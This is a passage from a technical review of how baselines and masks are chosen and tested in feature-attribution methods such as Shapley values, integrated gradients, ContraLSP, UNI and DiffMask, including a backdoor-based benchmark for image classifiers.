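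It does this by sorting the generated replacements into two clusters. For each replacement r, it selects the nearest members of the same cluster and random members of the other, then computes the average distances $D_{\text{same}}$ and $D_{\text{other}}$. The generator's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cntr}} = \max(0,\; D_{\text{other}} - D_{\text{same}} - 1) + \|r\|_1$$

Liu and colleagues add this to the usual preservation loss and a penalty on the number of unmasked values. They want r to be closer to the other cluster than to its own, but the first term is zero even when the other cluster is up to 1 unit further away than its own. The loss also compares generated values only with each other, so it does not by itself keep them close to recorded data, and the last term still pulls them towards zero.

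Replacement values typical of another class can also cause what Li and Janson call spoofing, because they add evidence against the original prediction. The mask must then keep enough variables to outweigh that evidence, which may be more than it would need to keep if the replacement values were uninformative.

ContraLSP nevertheless scored higher than Enguehard's method in most comparisons. On data from a hidden Markov model, removing parts of the method showed where the gain came from:

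| Method | Area under precision | Area under recall |
|---|---|---|
| Enguehard's generator | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| ContraLSP | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| ContraLSP without the contrastive loss | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| ContraLSP without the smoothing function | 0.77 | 0.80 |

The contrastive loss adds 0.02 to precision and 0.01 to recall, which is within or close to the variation between runs. The function that smooths the mask over time adds 0.13 to precision, so most of ContraLSP's performance here does not depend on its replacement values.

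A test that uses formulas instead of a trained network avoids doubt about what the network learned. The output was the sum of the squares of a few known entries, and ContraLSP raised recall from 0.88 to 0.97 when those entries covered only a few time steps. Zero is an especially suitable baseline value for this formula because it makes every term zero. On the MIMIC-III data, ContraLSP did better on seven of eight measures. For example, it raised the cross-entropy from 0.318 to 0.357 with zeros as the test replacement. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their generator, which uses no class labels, may not move the values far enough towards another class.

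### Time-series methods since 2025

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) favours the generator for clinical data because it can adapt to the whole series, and reports that mask-based scores rise as organ failure approaches. It also suggests constraining replacements to stay in distribution. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) is more critical of masking in general, arguing that masked or substituted series often fall outside the data distribution, which makes the network's outputs on them unreliable.

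One approach generates the masked values with a model of the data. According to *TimeSAE* (2026), the earlier method WinIT uses a generative model to reconstruct masked features and keep the series in distribution. Another method, TimeX, trains a second network that tolerates masked inputs, so its scores depend on how closely that network matches the one being explained.

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SHAPEX*, use a simple formula instead. They first learn short characteristic patterns and use them to divide a series into segments. When they mask a segment that runs from time s to time e, they replace it with a straight line between its end points:

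$$b_t = x_s + \frac{t-s}{e-s}\,(x_e - x_s)$$

For instance, a pulse of 70, 75, 90, 75, 70 becomes a flat line at 70, whereas a zero baseline would create a sudden drop. The line uses none of the values inside the segment, so it cannot reproduce the pulse. But a monitor designed to detect a pulse at regular intervals would still register the flat line as a missing beat. Huang and colleagues then calculate Shapley values with segments as the input variables.

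The mask can also act on something other than time points. Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers*, convert the series into coefficients that describe how strong each frequency is at each time. Their method, XACT, multiplies the coefficients by the mask and converts the result back into a series:

$$\hat{x} = T^{-1}\bigl(T(x) \odot M\bigr)$$

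Here T is the conversion and M is the mask. The objective preserves the prediction while penalising large masks, abrupt changes in the mask and high mask values where the signal is weak. Setting a coefficient to zero weakens an oscillation instead of setting the measurement to zero. XACT has no generator that could copy the input, but it goes back to using zero as a fixed baseline, this time for the coefficients. It located the relevant coefficients precisely in synthetic data, but no method was best on every measure for the two real data sets.

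### Baselines from unlearning

UNI, a method for images, also computes a separate baseline for each input. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024), in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, derive it from a copy of the network that has partly "unlearned" the image:

1. Starting from the network's weights θ, take one step in the direction that most increases the loss on the image x. The new weights are $\hat\theta = \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} / \|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\|$, with η = 1 in the experiments.
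2. Return to the original network and search for a small change δ to the image that makes its prediction match that of the altered network. The search minimises the divergence $D_{KL}\bigl(F(x;\hat\theta)\,\|\,F(x+\delta;\theta)\bigr)$ over ten steps of gradient descent.
3. After each step, rescale δ to a fixed length ε, set to 0.25.
4. Use b = x + δ as the baseline for integrated gradients on the original network.

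Choi and colleagues argue that UNI imposes no assumptions about colour or texture beyond those of the network. However, the limit ε does not come from the network, and it keeps the baseline very close to the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a change of length 0.25 has a root-mean-square size of about 0.0006 per value. They report that the baseline can erase important features, but such a small change can hardly remove a visible object. The change can alter the prediction while leaving the evidence in the picture, as with the nearly intact end point in Martino and Tschiatschek's example.

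Integrated gradients benefits from a baseline that differs only slightly from the image. Choi and colleagues show that the numerical error in each score is at most $M\|x-b\|^2/(2B)$, where x is the image, b is the baseline, B is the number of steps and M measures how sharply the gradient changes along the path. They also want the network's confidence to rise steadily from the baseline to the image. On ResNet-18, the rank correlation between position on the path and confidence was 0.97 for UNI and 0.69 for ordinary integrated gradients. UNI had the highest Insertion score of seven methods on all six networks. After an attack designed to alter the explanation without changing the predicted class, UNI retained 37.3 percent of its 1,000 highest-ranked pixels on ResNet-18, compared with 20.0 percent for integrated gradients.

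These results and the arguments about the path concern integrated gradients, whereas masking switches variables directly between two values. If masking replaced a patch with its UNI values, the patch would look almost unchanged, and the score would measure sensitivity to a small, carefully chosen disturbance. Like the neutral baselines discussed earlier, UNI also sets no target for partly masked images. The criticism of fixed colours also applies to masking, since replacing a black pixel with black has no effect.

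### Counterfactual baselines for medical images

Sometimes the evidence for a disease is that something is missing. In recordings of pressure in the oesophagus, for example, low values can mean that normal muscle contractions are absent. A zero baseline then resembles the disease, so the region that reveals it gets little or no score. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a healthy version of the same patient's image as the baseline. This baseline should show no evidence of the disease, look like a real medical image and stay close to the original.

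They generate this counterfactual image in two ways. One encodes the image in a compressed form, changes the code until the classifier favours "healthy", and decodes it. The other adds noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model that steers towards healthy images without using the classifier. They compared both with standard baselines on three data sets in which annotations mark the diseased region. The table gives the share of the total attribution that falls outside this region:

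| Baseline for integrated gradients | Oesophageal pressure | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred image | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Average over 50 training images as baselines | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Counterfactual from the compressed code | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Counterfactual from the diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |

The counterfactuals usually gave the lowest share of attribution outside the annotated region, although the blurred image did about as well on X-rays. Images of other healthy patients were less effective as baselines, which supports matching the baseline to the patient. But most of the attribution still falls outside the region in every case. The measure also assesses medical plausibility, and a classifier may rely on something the annotation does not cover.

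Geiger and colleagues support their proposal with two mathematical results. Suppose a perfect counterfactual b\* differs from x only in the variables responsible for the disease prediction. Integrated gradients then gives every other variable a score of zero, because the factor $x_i - b_i^*$ is zero, and the remaining scores add up to the difference in output between x and b\*. The same is true of Shapley values, because masking a variable with its own value never changes the output.

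The second result covers imperfect counterfactuals. Under smoothness assumptions, the error in the integrated gradients scores is at most a constant times the distance between the baseline b and b\*. A similar limit for masking, which is new here, needs only that the output changes by at most G per unit of distance in the input. Replacing b\* with b then changes the output on any masked sample by at most G‖b − b\*‖. Since a Shapley value averages differences between two such outputs,

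$$|\phi_i(b) - \phi_i(b^*)| \le 2G\,\|b-b^*\|_2$$

Both results limit only the largest possible error, so a baseline closer to b\* can still give worse scores.

The argument that intermediate images look realistic applies less easily to masking, because integrated gradients changes the whole image gradually from healthy to diseased, while masking can put a healthy patch in the middle of a lesion. The experiments did not test counterfactuals as baselines for masking.

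For both kinds of attribution, the generator also determines which variables can receive a score. Suppose a classifier detects a disease from a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray. If the generator makes the lungs look healthy but leaves the label unchanged, the label receives a score of zero, however much the classifier relies on it. Geiger and colleagues' condition that the baseline contain no evidence for the disease partly guards against this, because the classifier would still predict the disease from that image.

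## Testing whether a learned baseline removes the signal

Replacing a variable's value with a shared constant removes that value unless the two happen to be equal. A test of a learned baseline therefore mostly has to establish whether the constant adds a signal of its own. The correct baseline value for a trained network isn't known, so researchers have built functions for which they believe they know the correct value, measured how much interaction remains after masking, and checked how well the resulting scores predict changes in the output.

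### Functions with known answers

Counting every interaction effect takes too long, so Ren and colleagues train the baseline on a simpler loss. They build it from the marginal effect of variable i when the variables in S are present:

$$\Delta v_i(S) = v(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - v(x_S) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} I(L \cup \{i\})$$

If S is small, the sum contains only low-order effects, which are the kind that wrong baseline values create. One version of the loss adds up the absolute values of these marginal effects for sets S of up to λ variables. The other first averages the marginal effects over sets of the same size. The limit λ is half the number of variables for functions and tables, and a fifth for images.

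To test whether this loss leads to the right values, Ren and colleagues generated 100 functions from products, powers and sigmoids of variables that are 0 or 1. One contains the term sigmoid(3x₁x₂ − 3x₃ − 1.5), which exceeds one half only if x₁ and x₂ are 1 and x₃ is 0. The correct baseline values are 0, 0 and 1, because setting any one of the variables to its baseline value keeps the term below one half. They also used ten functions from earlier work by Tsang and colleagues, in which they could assign a correct value to 61 of the 92 variables. A learned value counted as correct if it was less than 0.5 from the assigned one.

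| Functions | Loss | Start at 0 | Start at 0.5 | Start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic functions | Averaged marginal effects | 98.06% | 98.70% | 98.70% |
| 100 synthetic functions | Individual marginal effects | 98.06% | 98.14% | 98.14% |
| Functions from Tsang and colleagues | Averaged marginal effects | 88.52% | 91.80% | 90.16% |
| Functions from Tsang and colleagues | Individual marginal effects | 86.89% | 91.80% | 90.16% |

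A baseline of zeros would also do well on the synthetic functions. Ren and colleagues list 20 of them in an appendix, and 187 of the 217 correct values (86 percent) are 0. The older functions are a harder test, because only 41 of their 61 correct values are close to 0. When the optimiser started at 1, where 20 values were already correct, it ended with 55 correct, so it clearly does more than keep its starting values.

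The tolerance of 0.5 is generous. Take f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where the correct baseline is (0, 0) and each variable should score 0.5. A learned baseline of (0.49, 0) would count as entirely correct, but it gives x₁ a score of 0.255 and x₂ a score of 0.745.

A deeper problem is that Ren and colleagues assigned the correct values using the same rule that guides the optimiser, which is that a baseline should activate as few patterns as possible. The accuracy figures therefore measure how well the optimiser finds the baseline that fits this definition. That is useful to know, because the loss covers only small sets and gradient descent can get stuck. But the test would give the same result even if the definition were a poor account of absence.

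In the example of the alarm with two detectors, the rule labels "triggered" as the correct baseline value for both detectors. Someone labelling them by hand would probably choose "not triggered", and an optimiser that followed the definition perfectly would score zero against those hand labels.

### Functions with known Shapley values

Ren and colleagues next tested the Shapley values, using functions made of sums and products. In the original collection, every correct baseline value is 0, so their method could not have done better than a zero baseline. They added terms with subtraction, such as 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1), so that the two could give different results. A Shapley value counted as correct if it was within 0.01 of the expected one. The comparison included SHAP, a widely used implementation of Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP, which approximates them from sampled masks.

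| Replacement | Correct Shapley values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 82.88% |
| Mean | 72.63% |
| Marginal draws, as in SHAP | 81.25% |
| Kernel SHAP | 33.88% |
| Conditional draws | 66.00% |
| Optimal baseline of Ren and colleagues | 100% |

This test is more circular than the test of baseline values. The expected scores come from dividing each pattern's effect equally among its variables. Shapley values do the same when the baseline leaves only those patterns, so the 100 percent result follows from the algebra. The gap between this result and the zero baseline's result depends largely on how many subtractions the functions contain.

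It is also doubtful that an optimiser found the baseline behind the 100 percent. One of the test functions is

$$f(x) = 1.15(x_5 - 0.91) - 1.98x_6(x_4 - 0.94) - 4.23x_7 - 5x_3 - 2.62x_1$$

At the input (0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the expected score of x₅ is 0.10, which requires a baseline value of 0.91. But the marginal effect of x₅ is

$$1.15(x_5 - 0.91) - 1.15(b_5 - 0.91) = 1.15(x_5 - b_5)$$

The number 0.91 cancels out of the training loss. For a variable that acts alone, such as x₅, the loss is proportional to the sum of |x₅ − b₅| over the data, which is smallest when b₅ is the median of x₅. Ren and colleagues drew test inputs in which each variable is 1 with probability 0.7. If the optimiser learned from inputs like these, it would set the baseline values of x₃, x₅ and x₇ to 1, and all three variables would score 0 instead of −5, 0.10 and −4.23. In the appendix, Ren and colleagues attribute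 the result to the optimal baseline values "defined in this paper", which suggests that these values came from the definition.

Ren and colleagues call SHAP's score of −0.010 for x₇ obviously incorrect, given the coefficient of −4.23. For a variable that acts alone, the score under marginal draws is the coefficient times the difference between the actual value and the average draw. To produce −0.010, the draws would have to average 0.998, almost the actual value of 1. Draws that average 0.7 would give −1.27. The score probably reflects the particular background data or a fault in the computation, so it is weak evidence against marginal draws in general.

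The last test of this kind uses images of handwritten digits. Ren and colleagues replaced the neural network with what they call a decision tree, which adds up the brightness of selected pixels. For a given digit, let V be the set of selected pixels and β a constant. The value function is the log-odds

$$v(x) = 40\Bigl(\sum_{i \in V} x_i - \beta\Bigr)$$

They take the correct score to be an equal share of v(x_N) for every pixel in V and 0 for all others. They report two versions, which apparently differ in how they select the pixels:

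| Pixels in V | Zero | Mean | SHAP | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness above 0.5 for this digit | 92.99% | 92.93% | 93.37% | 96.84% |
| Average and actual brightness both above 0.5 | 90.86% | 90.86% | 90.82% | 90.87% |

In the first version, 3.16 percent of scores are wrong with the learned baseline, compared with 7.01 percent with a baseline of zero. In the second, the learned baseline is better by 0.01 percentage points. Overall accuracy is high for every baseline because most pixels in a digit image never enter the sum, so they correctly score 0 whatever replaces them.

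The formula also contains no interactions between pixels for the method to find. The log-odds are a sum of separate pixel terms, so each pixel's Shapley value is 40(xᵢ − bᵢ) under any fixed baseline. Ren and colleagues treat the pixels in V as one AND pattern because losing any of them might push the probability below one half. That pattern appears in the final yes-or-no decision but not in the log-odds, which the Shapley values divide among the pixels.

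### Interaction left after masking

Real networks come without correct answers, so Ren and colleagues compare the interaction effects in an image before and after masking some of its patches:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{\sum_{S \subseteq N} |I'(S)| - \sum_{S \subseteq N} |I^{\text{noise}}(S)|}{\sum_{S \subseteq N} |I(S)|}\right]$$

Here I(S) is the effect of a set S in the original image, I′(S) is its effect after masking, and I^noise(S) is its effect in an image of white noise. Subtracting the noise term accounts for the weak effects that even a meaningless image produces. R falls when masking removes existing effects and rises when it creates new ones, so lower is better.

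Without the noise term, the product w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at (3, 4) has four effects under the baseline (1, 1), and their absolute values add up to 15w. Masking x_p leaves the effects of the empty set and {q}, whose absolute values add up to 5w, so the ratio is 1/3. Under the baseline (2, 3), the only nonzero effect is that of {p, q}. Masking x_p removes it, so the ratio is 0.

Ren and colleagues computed R on 20 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They divided each image into 8 × 8 patches and masked a random selection.

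| Replacement | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.1736 | 0.6630 |
| Mean | 0.3043 | 0.8042 |
| Blur | 0.4159 | 0.7288 |
| Conditional draws | 0.3780 | 0.4027 |
| Learned | 0.2185 | 0.1211 |

The learned baseline has the lowest value on both data sets, 28 percent below the next-lowest method on MNIST and 70 percent below on CIFAR-10. The older replacements rank differently on the two data sets. The mean does better than conditional draws on MNIST but is the worst of all on CIFAR-10. With 20 images per data set and no reported spread, the smaller differences may be due to chance.

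The learned baseline also started with an advantage, because its training loss already penalises interaction effects. R is broader than the loss because it covers sets of every size, and a baseline could in principle shrink the effects of small sets while enlarging those of large ones. The low R values are evidence that this did not happen, but they do not establish whether fewer interactions mean that less information remains.

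R also depends on the baseline used to compute the interaction effects, which Ren and colleagues do not specify for this test. If they used the same baseline for masking and for computing the effects, a proof in their appendix implies that every effect involving a masked patch is zero. The remaining effects would keep their original size, so R could not exceed 1. But zero masking on MNIST gave an R of 1.17, so at least in that case they must have computed the effects with a different baseline. If that was the learned baseline, the comparison would favour it.

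One benefit of a separate reference is that R can detect a failure that the training objective rewards. If a per-input baseline copies the image, masking changes nothing, so R stays near 1 even though the count of interaction effects is at its minimum.

An experiment with adversarial examples, images altered slightly to mislead a network, illustrates that failure. Ren and colleagues started the baseline at the altered image, optimised it and measured its distance from the original image. The distance fell from 2.33 to 0.43 and from 2.53 to 1.15 for two networks trained on MNIST, and from 1.19 to 1.11 for a network trained on CIFAR-10. They regard this as a success because the optimiser removed abnormal patterns and recovered the original image. But a baseline close to the original image masks that image poorly, and the same result would appear if the optimiser were moving towards the trivial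 solution b = x.

### Insertion and Deletion scores

A baseline can also be tested through the attributions it produces. A Deletion test replaces the variables from highest score to lowest and plots the output after each step. A good attribution makes the output fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. An Insertion test starts with every variable replaced and restores them in the same order, so a good attribution should give a large area. Both tests need a replacement value of their own.

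Picard and colleagues measured how much the choice of replacement matters for the image classifier ResNet50. They ran Deletion tests on more than 15 attribution methods and 2,000 photographs, and varied the replacement among single colours, noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and partial removal of the image's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed strongly with the replacement, so someone could choose a replacement that favours a particular method.

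In a linear model, the best order for masking variables depends on the replacement values. If f(x) = Σwᵢxᵢ + c, replacing variable i with bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), regardless of which other variables are replaced. The best order therefore starts with the variable that has the largest product. With weights (2, 1) and input (1, 3), replacing with zeros gives products of 2 for x₁ and 3 for x₂, so an attribution should rank x₂ first. With the replacement (0, 2), the products are 2 and 1, so it should rank x₁ first.

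Picard and colleagues prove that when the test replaces variables with zero, the optimal attributions are occlusion, integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and RISE, which averages outputs over random masks. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a variable xᵢ with weight wᵢ, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average, regardless of the value of xᵢ. They find that the optimal methods are then saliency and SmoothGrad, which both rank variables by the gradient alone. Positive noise raises the output when a weight is positive, so the direction of the ranking depends on the sign convention. The same methods are optimal for Insertion.

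In a linear model, Shapley values computed with a baseline b equal wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), which gives the best possible ranking when the test also replaces variables with their values in b. A learned baseline would therefore win a test that uses the learned values, and a zero baseline would win a test that uses zeros. Neither result would show which baseline removes more of the signal. Deep networks follow this pattern less closely, but it is still a reason to test with replacement values that none of the competing methods used.

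Insertion rankings were much more stable over 11 replacements and 14,000 explanations, but Picard and colleagues attribute this stability to a flaw. On average, about 80 percent of the Insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, judged by their distance from the training images in feature space. Most of the Deletion score came from images close to the training data, because a Deletion test starts with an intact photograph.

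Their explanation is that an Insertion test mainly rewards attributions that make the image resemble the training images again within a few steps, and that this depends little on the replacement. The rankings may therefore be repeatable without reflecting how the network handles ordinary photographs. This weakens the Insertion results for FRInGe and UNI, which both outperformed rival methods on such tests. Blücher and colleagues had proposed a score called SRG to make rankings more consistent, but Picard and colleagues tested more methods and replacements and found that some inconsistency remained.

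### Planting a signal in advance

One way to avoid this circularity is to train a network to use a signal that the experimenter controls. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, do this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a classifier choose a fixed class whenever a trigger pattern appears in the image. They retrain a classifier on mislabelled images that contain the trigger, then apply each attribution method to its predictions. A good method should give the trigger high scores, because the training made the trigger responsible for the prediction.

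The benchmark checks the scores by replacing the highest-ranked pixels with those from the same image before the trigger was added. The replacement for the trigger is therefore known and comes from an ordinary image. Yang and colleagues contrast this with tests that use zeros or noise, which can change the prediction merely by making the image unusual. They also object to retraining the network on masked inputs, as Izzo and colleagues did in one of their tests, because the test then measures a different network from the one the scores describe.

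They rate existing benchmarks on four criteria:

- The test leaves the explained network unchanged.
- The inputs stay within the usual distribution.
- The correct attribution is known.
- The measure responds to errors in the attribution.

By their own rating, the backdoor benchmark earns 3.5 of 4 points, compared with 2 for Insertion and Deletion.

The benchmark evaluates attribution methods, but a similar design could test a learned baseline. One would learn the baseline on the network with the backdoor, use it to cover the trigger, and compare the network's output with its output on the clean image. If the two outputs agree, the baseline has removed the planted signal without adding another. The correct answer would not depend on a count of interactions. A baseline that passes this test could still fail on natural features, since a trigger is usually a much simpler signal than the overlapping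 cues in a photograph.

Graph networks allow another independent comparison because they accept inputs of different sizes. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) explains predictions about molecules, using atoms as the input variables. It computes scores in two ways, giving absent atoms average feature values or deleting them and running the network on the rest of the molecule, to check that its approximation method works for each. One could also check how closely the output with a learned baseline matches the output after deletion. But deleting an atom breaks its bonds and changes how information travels through the network, so deletion may add a signal too.

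### Repeated runs and unseen inputs

A learned baseline would be hard to defend if it changed with each run of the optimiser. Ren and colleagues repeated the test on the 100 synthetic functions with three random seeds. The average accuracy was 98.00, 98.84 and 98.14 percent for starting values of 0, 0.5 and 1, with standard deviations of at most 0.10 percentage points. For networks trained on real data, starting from zeros or from means led to similar baseline values, except for a few variables with several local minima. The optimisation took one to four hours per network on a single graphics card, so repeating it is practical.

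Agreement between runs rules out an unreliable search as a source of error. It does not rule out a flawed objective, because every run would then converge on the same unsuitable value. For example, when a variable acts alone, the optimiser reliably finds the median, which for a yes-or-no variable is the more common answer.

Even if every run learns the same baseline, results can differ on unseen inputs. Suppose a yes-or-no variable acts alone with a coefficient of 3 and equals 1 in 60 percent of the training rows. The learned baseline value is 1, so a person with the value 1 scores 0. If only 40 percent of the people the network is later used on have the value 1, learning the baseline from their data would give a value of 0, and the same person would score 3. Learning the baseline on one part of the data and measuring the loss on another would detect accidental differences between samples,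 but detecting a change in the population requires data from the new population.

Li and Janson held back prompts in this way in their experiment on factual recall. Ren and colleagues do not say whether they also used the 20 images behind each R value to learn the baseline. A shared baseline has only as many adjustable numbers as an input has values, so it is less likely to overfit than a baseline fitted to a single input.

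Masks, like inputs, can differ from those used in training. A Shapley value gives equal total weight to each possible number of other variables present, from 0 to n − 1. The training loss covers only marginal effects with at most half of the variables present for tabular data, and at most a fifth for images. It therefore leaves out masks that carry about half of a Shapley value's weight for tabular data and about four fifths for images. A useful test would separately report how the baseline performs on these masks, which have more variables present.

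### Different baselines for different questions

All these tests assume that some baselines represent absence better than others. On another view, no baseline is correct, because a score always compares the input with something, and changing the baseline changes the comparison. Heidari and Rabusseau describe the baseline as a modelling decision that defines the game whose payoff the Shapley values divide. On this view, Ren and colleagues measured how often other methods answer the question they posed, and a low percentage is not evidence against a method that answers a different question.

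The paper's example supports this. In the function with the term −1.98x₆(x₄ − 0.94), x₆ scores −0.06 under the baseline presented as correct, 0.87 under zeros and 0.19 under means. The score of −0.06 depends on setting x₄ to 0.94, a value it never takes because the inputs in this test are all 0 or 1. If x₄ records whether a machine is on, 0.87 is the average of x₆'s effect when the machine is on and its effect when the machine is off.

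Another of their functions contains the term −4.52x₈, which is 0 at the input's value of x₈ = 0 and −2.26 at the average value of 0.5. Having x₈ at 0 therefore raises the output by 2.26 compared with the average, and the mean baseline gives it a score of 2.26. They list this score as an error because they expect a score of 0 when the term is zero. But a person with no debts, for example, may reasonably want to know that this helped their application compared with an average applicant.

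Two papers from 2026 seem to suggest that all baselines give similar scores, which would make the choice matter little. Heidari and Rabusseau conclude that Shapley values are robust to the baseline, but their figures show only that their approximation works for each of three baselines, not whether the three sets of scores resemble each other. For 30 small molecules per baseline, they compared their estimates with exact scores under the same baseline. The cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.997 with means, 0.976 with zeros and 0.998 with ones.

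The same experiment suggests that they may not. The standard deviation of the output across masked samples was about 0.2 with baselines of means or zeros, but 6.45 with baselines of ones. *OperatorSHAP* found a small difference between zero and mean baselines, but this result has a similar limit because the paper also judged each attribution against its own baseline.

Different baselines give different comparisons, and a comparison is useful only if someone wants it. A customer can understand being compared with an average applicant or with an applicant at the bank's threshold. The baseline with the fewest interactions compares the customer with whatever values make the network's output simplest to describe, which may suit an engineer studying the network's internal logic.

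Plausibility is a poor way to choose between attributions. In a network that predicts income, Ren and colleagues prefer their scores partly because occupation ranks above marital status, which they find somewhat consistent with life experience. They also fault a rival method for giving a large positive score to a capital gain of zero. Both judgements are based on what affects income in the real world. But a network trained on census records may rely heavily on marital status, in which case a high score for it would accurately describe the network.

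## How a learned baseline can carry information about the output

Leakage occurs when information about the output reaches the masked sample other than through the variables that keep their values. Learned baselines allow it by three routes:

- The replacement values depend on the input or its label.
- A shared constant makes the network favour one class.
- The choice of which variables to mask reveals the class.

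### A baseline fitted to the input it replaces

De Cao and colleagues normally train DiffMask's mask predictor and baseline on a whole data set, but in an ablation study they fitted the method to a single sentence. The version they used masks BERT's hidden states (the vectors the model computes for each token at each layer) by replacing them with one learned vector per layer. DiffMask then masked every hidden state, because it had learned a baseline specific to that sentence.

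The objective favors masking every state and learning a baseline that reproduces the output. Masking everything reduces the count of unmasked states to zero, and the only remaining requirement is that the output stay close to the original. The baseline vector has 768 adjustable numbers and only has to reproduce one prediction. The resulting explanation marks no state as important, regardless of what the model computed.

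The count of interaction effects and Enguehard's generator have a similar weakness, since a copy of the input satisfies both objectives. But DiffMask's baseline doesn't have to resemble the input, because any vector that leads to the same prediction will do. Measuring the distance between the baseline and the original values would therefore not reveal the problem. Dropping the learned baseline didn't solve it. When De Cao and colleagues fitted masks to a single sentence without a learned baseline, the method had difficulty finding any meaningful pattern.

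Fitting one baseline to many inputs prevents the failure if the predictions vary enough. When everything is masked, the network gives the same output for every text, apart from any effect of text length. Suppose that before masking, the network is certain that some texts are positive and others are negative, and let q be the probability of "positive" on the fully masked text. The divergence from the original prediction is −ln q for a positive text and −ln(1 − q) for a negative one. For any q, at least one of these is ln 2 (about 0.693) or more, which is above the margin of 0.5 that DiffMask uses for sentiment. To stay within the margin, the masks must leave part of at least some texts visible.

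This protection weakens when one class dominates, because DiffMask's penalty controls the total divergence and not the divergence of each text. If a share π of the predictions is positive, the lowest average divergence under complete masking is

$$-\pi \ln \pi - (1-\pi)\ln(1-\pi)$$

The average is 0.693 for equal shares but only 0.325 for a 90–10 split. It falls below 0.5 once one class makes up slightly more than 80 percent of the predictions, and a suitable baseline could then satisfy the penalty with every token masked.

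Fitting a baseline to many inputs also fails if each class has its own baseline. Yang and colleagues mention a method by Pan and colleagues that computes a separate adversarial reference for each class. If one instead fitted each class's baseline to preserve the predictions for that class, masking every variable would barely change any prediction. An input's Shapley values would then sum to about zero, even if thousands of texts shared its baseline.

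### A constant that favours one class

The variation on Li and Janson's two-input classifier showed that a least-loss constant can reproduce the class frequencies in the data. To see how this affects attribution scores, suppose a network is certain of every prediction and 90 percent of its predictions are positive. When every variable is masked, the constant that best preserves these predictions makes the network 90 percent confident in the positive class. The table compares this constant with a neutral baseline. Losses are in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms.

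| | Learned constant, output 0.9 | Neutral baseline, output 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss for a positive input | 0.105 | 0.693 |
| Loss for a negative input | 2.303 | 0.693 |
| Average loss | 0.325 | 0.693 |

If the value function is the logarithm of the predicted class's probability, it is 0 on the original input and the negative of the loss on the fully masked input. The Shapley values therefore sum to that loss. If ten variables contribute equally to each prediction, each gets a value of about 0.011 for a positive input and 0.230 for a negative one. With the neutral baseline, each would get 0.069 in both cases.

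The ranking of the variables within one input can stay the same, but comparisons between inputs become misleading. Suppose an auditor counts the variables that score above 0.05. With the neutral baseline, all ten variables exceed this threshold for every input. With the learned constant, none exceed it for the positive inputs and all ten do for the negative ones, although the network may process both kinds of input in the same way.

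Using log-odds reduces the imbalance but does not remove it. A baseline output of 0.9 corresponds to log-odds of about 2.2, so the scores sum to about 1.8 for an input with log-odds of 4 and about −6.2 for one with log-odds of −4. The imbalance was more extreme in the example of the alarm with two detectors, where the baseline "triggered" gave both detectors a score of 0 whenever the alarm sounded.

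One can defend the small positive scores as an accurate comparison with the network's usual prediction, since a positive prediction is unsurprising if 90 percent of predictions are positive. But a small score could then mean either that the variable has little effect or that the baseline already produces nearly the same output. To tell which, the reader needs v(x_∅), the output on the baseline alone.

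Giving both classes equal total weight during fitting would move the best output to 0.5 and make the two losses equal, but it would raise the average loss on the actual data from 0.325 to 0.693. Li and Janson attribute any loss above the minimum to spoofing, so the reweighted constant would be worse by their criterion.

The imbalance also affects learned masks. If each input has to stay within a margin of 0.5, the mask can hide all of a positive input, at a loss of 0.105, but must leave some evidence visible in a negative one. A mask that keeps no variables would then identify the input as positive.

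### A mask that reveals the class

Shapley values use every subset of variables with the same weights for all inputs, so their masks carry no information about a particular input. Learned masks depend on the input, and so do the masks in Insertion and Deletion tests, because the attribution scores determine them. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) shows how such masks can reveal the class.

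They analyse tests that retrain a classifier on masked images and use its accuracy to judge the attribution. Let C be the class, M the mask and x̂ the masked image. The mutual information I(C; x̂) measures how much x̂ reduces uncertainty about C, and it limits the accuracy that a classifier can reach. One can split the joint information in x̂ and M in two ways, depending on which of them comes first:

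$$I(C; \hat{x}, M) = I(C; M) + I(C; \hat{x} \mid M) = I(C; \hat{x}) + I(C; M \mid \hat{x})$$

Rearranging the second equality gives Rong and colleagues' decomposition:

$$I(C; \hat{x}) = \underbrace{I(C; \hat{x} \mid M)}_{\text{feature information}} + \underbrace{I(C; M)}_{\text{mask information}} - \underbrace{I(C; M \mid \hat{x})}_{\text{mitigator}}$$

Feature information, which the test should measure, is what the masked image adds about the class for someone who already knows the mask. Mask information is what the mask alone reveals about the class. The mitigator is the class information in the mask that the masked image does not contain. If removed pixels have a reserved colour, anyone can read the mask off the masked image, so the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full.

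Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so the test masks it. The values below are a new calculation for equally common sides and a plain background:

| | Grey patch over the object | Fill that matches the background |
|---|---|---|
| Feature information | 0 | 0 |
| Mask information | 0.693 | 0.693 |
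| Mitigator | 0 | 0.693 |
| Class information in the masked image | 0.693 | 0 |

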